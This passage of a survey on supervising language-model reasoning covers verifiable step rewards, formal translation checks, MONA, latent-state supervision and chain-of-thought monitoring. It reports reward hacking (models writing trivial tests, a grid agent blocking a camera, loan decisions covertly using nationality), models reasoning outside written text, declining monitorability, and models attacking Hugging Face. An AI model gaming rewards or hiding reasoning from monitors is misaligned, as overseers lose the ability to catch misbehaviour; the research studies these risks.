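where r_k is the score for one kind of claim and w_k is its weight. The weights shift toward the claims that the model gets wrong most often. The weight on recognizing checks fell from 1/7 to 0.05 within 20 training steps, while the weight on predicting how play continues reached 0.24. As in PRoSFI, GRPO receives only the total, so it doesn't assign credit to each claim separately.

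| Model | Training | Best move found | Average win-rate error | Captures described correctly | Choice fits the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 39.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then answer rewards | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 21.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 61.5% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 46.3% | 97.8% |
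| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then answer rewards | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 12.0% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 52.3% | 98.5% |

Training that rewarded only the chosen move made both models much better at choosing moves and much worse at explaining them. VPS kept the improvement in choosing moves and also improved the explanations. The win-rate column counts a missing estimate as an error of 100 points, so some of the difference there may come from analyses that omitted good moves. The Qwen model considered 1.6 different moves on average when rewarded only for its move, compared with 3.1 under VPS.

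VPS also directly rewards the properties that these columns measure. For a more independent comparison, Kim and colleagues had three language models rate the analyses from 1 to 5. At equal accuracy, VPS averaged 3.42 with Qwen, while a model trained on answers alone averaged 2.58. The model trained on answers alone had never learned the template, which probably lowered its ratings for completeness and clarity.

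A small test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Answer rewards raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, and VPS raised it to 76.3%. The share of correct calculations rose from 63.8% after fine-tuning to 65.8% with answer rewards and 90.5% with VPS, although the paper's abstract describes answer rewards as making the arithmetic worse. Agreement between the reasoning and the final answer fell from 82.1% to 62.1% with answer rewards and rose to 88.9% with VPS.

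The arithmetic check would still pass the earlier solution that claimed "there are 2 days in a day", because its multiplication was correct.

The checks added little training time because Stockfish had evaluated the positions in advance. A training step took about 630 seconds with VPS and 610 without it. Scoring the reasoning with GPT-4o-mini instead took about 25% longer, and two other judges rated the resulting analyses lower. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded a style of thinking out loud rather than accurate claims.

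### Compiling the prose afterward

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate finished solutions and don't train the model at all. Their system works as follows:

- A model solves the problem in numbered steps.
- A separate call to a language model lists the problem's facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. It doesn't include the solution, so the model can't omit a constraint to make the solution look right.
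- Another call translates the solution into a small language in which every step computes, assumes, deduces or concludes something.
- A program checks that steps cite only earlier results, repeats the calculations, and tests any constraints written as executable expressions.
- A language model judges the remaining constraints and the deductions.
- If a check fails, the solver receives a description of the error and tries again, for up to five rounds.

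In the five-step algebra attempt from earlier, repeating the last calculation would not reveal the error, because 4 + 2 does equal 6. But a constraint such as `3*x + y == 18` would fail at the end, where the left side equals 22. The judge would probably have to find the faulty expansion in step 3, since that step manipulates an unknown instead of computing a value.

The table shows success rates on 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, 300 planning tasks in a grid world, and a set of stories about family relationships. Chain-of-Verification is an earlier method in which a model drafts questions to check its own answer.

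| Solver | Method | Mathematics | Planning | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Alone | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chain-of-Verification | 3.3% | 13.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | VeryTrace | 26.7% | 36.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | Alone | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

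VeryTrace always uses the Qwen model to translate and judge, so Llama's gains may come largely from a stronger model's criticism. The Qwen rows are a fairer test, and in them VeryTrace is far ahead on planning, ahead by one problem in mathematics, and slightly behind on kinship.

The program handled 81% of the checks on calculations in mathematics but only 3% of those on the kinship stories. When Zhong and colleagues replaced all the mechanical checks with a model's judgment, success fell from 90.0% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning tasks. That left no gain over the solver alone in mathematics, but most of the gain remained in planning, where success averaged 86.7% across all three task sizes, compared with 60.3% for the solver alone.

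The paper tests the verifier alone on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, which contains the benchmark's easiest problems. The verifier accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. The paper doesn't measure how many steps are valid in the repaired solutions.

### A false step with a valid proof

A prover certifies a formal statement, which may differ from what the prose meant. Suppose a solution contains this argument:

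> Every student passed some exam. So there is an exam that every student passed.

The argument is invalid. If Ana passed only algebra and Ben passed only biology, the first sentence is true and the second is false. With x standing for students and y for exams, a faithful translation is

∀x ∃y Passed(x, y), therefore ∃y ∀x Passed(x, y),

where ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists". No sound prover can derive the second formula from the first. But if the translator puts the quantifiers of the first sentence in the wrong order, the step becomes trivial to prove in Lean:

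```lean
example (Student Exam : Type) (Passed : Student → Exam → Prop)
    (h : ∃ y, ∀ x, Passed x y) : ∃ y, ∀ x, Passed x y := h
```

Lean correctly accepts this because the conclusion is identical to the hypothesis. The mistake happened before Lean received the problem, so a reward based on Lean's output would reinforce the false step. In calculus, the same kind of swap turns continuity into uniform continuity, which x² does not satisfy on any unbounded interval.

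In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) survey translation into first-order logic, the logic that uses these quantifiers. They point out that nobody can judge whether a formula is faithful without knowing what its symbols stand for, so they separate choosing a vocabulary from translating a sentence into it. For example, the single predicate `PassedSomeExam(x)` can express the first sentence about the students, but not which exam they passed. A translator restricted to this predicate couldn't state the false conclusion.

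### How faithful translations are

Models translate ordinary language into logic fairly well when they are given the vocabulary for the formulas. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to test whether models' formulas were logically equivalent to reference formulas. OpenAI's o3-mini produced equivalent formulas for 94% of 159 textbook exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a dataset of short stories that experts translated into logic.

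Many of the experts' formulas are wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined 275 FOLIO entries and found errors in 42.5% of the formalizations, including misplaced quantifiers and missing information. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 50.9% to 74.2%. Some entries are stories of about six sentences, which count as correct only if every sentence is correct. Gemma's accuracy was 82.7% when the 17.8% of entries with more than one defensible reading were excluded.

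The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better, but small error rates add up over a long solution. If each sentence has an independent 94% chance of being translated faithfully, a 20-sentence solution has only a 29% chance of being translated without error. Many of the errors would make a valid step fail rather than a false one pass, but training would then penalize good reasoning.

Results are much worse for some other formal languages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

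### Checking the translation

A solver can compare a translation with a reference formula, but cruder measures can be misleading. One similarity score ignores quantifiers, so a formula with "there exists" in place of "for all" gets full marks, while a correct translation that combines "is a country" and "is in the EU" into one predicate gets only 0.875. According to the survey of first-order logic, one project used this score as part of the reward for training a translator.

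New reasoning has no reference formula, so researchers look for other evidence that a translation is faithful. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) has a model translate a formula back into prose and then into a formula again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, and if they aren't, the system tries to repair the translation step that failed.

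A round trip can miss the error in the student example. The wrong formula becomes "There is an exam that every student passed", which a model can correctly translate back into the same wrong formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that back-translation is not always reliable. Its method checks whether each clause of the original has a counterpart in the formal version, and vice versa.

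Another approach in the survey compares two candidate translations. If they aren't equivalent, a solver produces a situation in which one is true and the other false, and a language model decides which candidate fits the original sentence. In the student example, that situation could be the case of Ana and Ben. It's easier to judge whether "every student passed some exam" is true of two people than to compare nested quantifiers. But the method works only if at least one candidate is right.

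Language models can also judge translations directly. In the FOLIO audit, Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas. It approved about half of the data, and more than 97% of the formulas in that half were correct. A developer could reward only steps whose translations pass such a filter, although this might exclude the hardest steps. The survey still considers checking a translation's meaning an open problem, because solvers can check only part of the meaning and model judges can't guarantee that a translation is correct.

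### Where the approach has worked

Training with checkable statements has improved reasoning in synthetic logic puzzles, chess and school arithmetic. Checking and repairing finished solutions has helped with contest mathematics and grid-world planning. It has also helped with kinship stories when a model does most of the judging. In the logic puzzles and chess, the researchers chose the vocabulary in advance and could check each statement with little computation.

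These experiments don't cover legal arguments, medical reasoning or research mathematics in prose, where much of the work is deciding how to represent the problem. The survey found almost no complete systems that reliably formalize large collections of ordinary text. In the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, a human wrote the one-line statement that the agents had to prove. Writing statements by hand is practical for a single theorem, but not for every line of the millions of attempts a model makes during training.

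## Should supervision fall on the written reasoning, the hidden activations or neither?

Even where developers can check a chain of thought, they may not want to reward it. Some researchers think supervising the written steps is the safest way to train a model. Others supervise the hidden activations, because a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Still others would reward neither, so that people can keep learning from what a model writes.

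### Trusting a method

In a 2022 essay for Ought, an organization that was building an AI research assistant, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for supervising steps. They pointed out that engineers hadn't seen results from similar telescopes, but expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, archaeologists can't look up the age of the first stone tools, but they can work it out from the age of the surrounding sediment.

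Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI systems because of how the systems reach their answers. They propose that developers split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and train the system on human demonstrations and judgments of each. To find out whether iron supplements help someone, for example, a system would search for studies, keep the randomized ones with a similar population and a low risk of bias, and summarize them. A person can judge each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements work.

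The essay claims that the method works for tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time, such as forecasts over several decades, and that it gives a capable system no outcome measure to game. It also concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that end-to-end systems outperformed structured ones in vision and language. In 2022, the authors thought it was still unclear which approach would prevail. On reasoning tasks with checkable answers, the published training recipes of 2026 mostly reward results.

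Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that supervising each reasoning step has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. Step labels reward a chain of thought that people endorse, and in their experiments these labels also produced a better reward model than labels on final answers did. But they used their process reward model (PRM) only to choose among finished solutions, and training on PRM scores has often led to reward hacking.

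### Approval without later rewards

Step rewards can also be gamed if training passes later rewards back to earlier steps, because an early step can then earn credit for making a later test easier to pass. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes not passing later rewards back.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action a in a state s is the one that maximizes

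r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with a judgment made in advance:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. The table shows the incentives with made-up numbers.

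| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favors trivial tests, and MONA removes the reason to avoid thorough ones without actively favoring them. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training wrote overly simple tests and earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same reward for each step. The setting was somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

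A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model's decisions still depended on nationality. After training with MONA they didn't, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

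The researchers also built a small grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in. Agents that optimized over enough future steps learned to block the camera and push in two blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to optimize over more steps to complete the task, which brought them closer to the number of steps at which they began to block the camera.

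MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval, r_A. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model finished the task after each rewrite, and the quality of its decision served as the approval. The decisions then depended on nationality again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude step labels based on observed outcomes, including Math-Shepherd's. By the same reasoning, VinePPO and ProVer lack this protection, since both evaluate a step by letting the model finish the task from there and checking the result. Such methods help with credit assignment, but they bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

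Almost by definition, MONA yields less of the measured reward than ordinary training, and it may miss good strategies that no overseer understands. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also can't prevent gaming within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test outputs. And the agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

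In MONA, a step ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so a chain of thought and the action that follows it would usually count as one step. MONA therefore restricts which rewards an action can receive, without requiring anyone to grade the reasoning line by line.

### Rewarding hidden states

Judging written steps is less useful if the text doesn't match the computation. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that a model's activations can contain a correct partial solution even when its written reasoning goes wrong. Some models are also designed to do more of their reasoning in hidden states. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, repeatedly passes its hidden state through the same block of layers before producing a token.

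Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, applied step rewards to Huginn. The method decodes the state after each of eight passes into text, and the language model GPT-4.1-nano scores each text for its quality and its progress toward a solution. The average of these two scores, after rescaling, is a number R_k between 0 and 1. The reward for the whole attempt is

R = 0.7 · C + 0.3 · Σ_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{k−1} R_k,

where C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

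The step scores can add as much as 2.3 to the reward, more than three times what a correct answer adds, because their sum has eight terms and can reach 7.7. Ren nonetheless describes the weights as favoring the outcome. GRPO also receives only the total, which doesn't show which pass went wrong.

| Training | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 24.1% |
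| Answer rewards | 8 | 14.5% | 6.3% | 24.6% |
| Answer and step rewards | 8 | 17.8% | 6.9% | 26.1% |
| No reinforcement learning | 32 | 24.9% | 11.2% | 28.0% |

With only 500 training problems, step rewards raised the GSM8K score 3.2 points above that of answer rewards alone. This closed only 38% of the gap to the 32-pass model on GSM8K, though Ren describes the result as approaching that model's. When Ren shortened the loop to four passes, all three versions scored between 8.0% and 8.6%, perhaps because the early states contained too little reasoning to grade.

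The grader is another weak point. On a problem about making tables from planks, the text decoded after the third pass multiplied the price of a table by the number of planks and got a profit of $222,000, though the final answer was the correct $12,000. Ren notes that the grader sometimes overrates such mistakes, so training could reinforce wrong mathematics that sounds plausible.

### Why a hidden state has no correct value

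The grader in LSRL reads decoded text because nobody could say which numbers the hidden state itself should contain. Suppose one network stores y = 3 as the vector (3, 0), and its next layer reads the first number. Another network stores it as (0, 3) and reads the second number. Both compute the same thing from different vectors. In general, if the next layer multiplies a state h by weights W, then for any invertible matrix M,

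W h = (W M⁻¹)(M h).

For any invertible matrix M, replacing a hidden state h with M h and the weight matrix W applied to it with W M⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged. A developer can therefore specify what a state should encode, but not which vector should encode it.

Training methods avoid this problem by supervising something that can be read from the state. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) uses arithmetic problems in which each variable depends on earlier ones. The model is trained to compute one more level of variables with each pass, so that a linear layer can predict their values from the hidden states. The correct values are known exactly, as they were for Kim and Suzuki's products.

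Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, use written steps as the target instead. They train models that replace the chain of thought with a fixed number of hidden states, each of which goes back into the model as if it were a token. During training, a separate decoder has to write the k-th step, such as 12 × 3 = 36, from the k-th hidden state alone:

L_step = −Σ_k log p(s_k | z_k),

where z_k is the hidden state and s_k is the text of the step. The gradient flows through the decoder into the model. After training, the researchers remove the decoder, so it adds no cost in use.

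Step supervision solved a problem in an earlier method, Coconut, which trains the hidden states only through the final answer. When Wei and colleagues gave Coconut five hidden states, its accuracy fell to 12.5%. The states had become nearly identical and lost most information about operators such as plus and minus. With step supervision, training remained stable even with 8 or 16 states.

On school arithmetic problems, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2, a small model, from 36.6% to 44.8%. A version of GPT-2 that wrote out its steps scored 42.7%. SIM-CoT helped less with CODI, a method that already learns from complete written solutions. It raised CODI's accuracy from 42.0% to 42.6% with GPT-2, and by 3.0 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

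A successful read-out doesn't prove that the state contains the finished step. The decoder in SIM-CoT has the same architecture as the language model, so it may be able to compute part of the step itself. If the state z_k contained only 12, 3 and a multiplication sign, the decoder could still write 36. A linear layer can compute much less, but even a correct linear read-out doesn't show that the model uses the value later.

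Reinforcement learning is also harder on hidden states because its update formula needs token probabilities, which a written chain provides and hidden states do not. *SLPO* (2026) calls constructing a tractable likelihood for hidden states an open question. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) trains a model that switches between text and hidden reasoning, rewarding the whole output but computing gradients only through the text.

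### Leaving the reasoning unrewarded

People can read a chain of thought, but they can't read hidden states directly. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations argue for protecting this advantage. They recommend that developers monitor the written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Pressure on the written reasoning can make it less informative, but training that rewards only results puts no direct pressure on it except to help produce those results.

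Their argument rests partly on how a transformer works. Within one token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. It can return to the lower layers only through the text the model writes, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. On hard tasks, the text must therefore contain some of the reasoning, but it may not contain all of it, and people may not understand it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much serial reasoning an architecture can do without writing it down.

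Monitoring chains of thought has practical value. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes it as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, cites an example from the policy researcher Peter Wildeford: after several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their chains of thought were among the few sources investigators could use to reconstruct what had happened.

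Developers' statements from 2026 partly show whether they reward reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". This describes an aim and doesn't establish that OpenAI has always achieved it. OpenAI also hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from such supervision.

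Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose to apply R1's safety reward to the whole response, including the reasoning.

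Leaving the reasoning unrewarded may not be enough to keep it useful. R1-Zero still mixed languages when it was trained with answer rewards. Pachocki thinks OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Reasoning increasingly blends with messages and tool calls that developers have to supervise, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor.

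The dispute now includes architecture. Kahn writes that Astra does part of its computation with recurrent depth, the kind of loop found in Huginn. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, answered that other companies might go further and called for an industry standard. Kokotajlo and Pachocki both coauthored the 2025 paper, and TNW (2026) points out that the two sides had agreed fourteen months earlier on what should happen next.

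A reward on reasoning can also be designed to keep it informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) improved monitorability by training models for it directly, both in models where it had declined and in models where it hadn't. The paper does not settle how well these gains persist through further training. Still, the result is evidence that rewards on the chain of thought are not all equally harmful.

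### Does an exact check carry the same risk?

Korbak and colleagues list valid reasoning steps, brevity, style and inoffensive content as properties that process supervision might reward. Such supervision might make models reason more safely but also make their reasoning harder to monitor, so they want more research on the trade-off. They think developers might reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if alignment improved greatly.

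Validity is worth treating differently from the other properties because fluent wording can raise a learned judge's score for a false step but doesn't affect an exact check. In the earlier algebra attempt, Lean could not derive 4y + 2 = 18 from the equation before it, however the step was worded. If the check is sound and the translation is faithful, a model therefore gets no reward for making a false step look convincing.

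But written reasoning can be valid without showing how the model reached its answer. A model could recall an answer from memory and then write a correct derivation of it, and every line would pass the check. Monitors also look for goals and intentions, and a proof assistant can't verify statements about those.

There is little evidence on this question. Kim and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that exact checks can make models' moves fit their written analyses better than answer rewards do. However, the training rewarded that agreement directly, and agreement doesn't show that the analysis led to the move. Chen and colleagues' logic puzzles provide evidence about whether the reasoning is sound, but not about what it would tell a reader about the model's motives.

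In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the reward for the rewritten text by mistake, and ordinary training still produced much the same result. This suggests that the dependence on nationality came from the reward for the final decision, not from the judgment of the text, and that answer rewards carry a risk of their own. A better test of exact checks would train separate copies of one model with answer rewards, a learned judge or an exact verifier, then compare how well people could predict each copy's behavior from its reasoning.

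Formal proof can avoid much of the conflict. A model can reason freely in prose and then submit a proof, and Lean can check every tactic and lemma without anyone grading the prose. The training signal can then be dense and exact while the chain of thought receives no direct reward. Proof and reasoning are harder to separate in agents that use Lean while they think, because rewarding each partial proof would again mean rewarding part of the reasoning.
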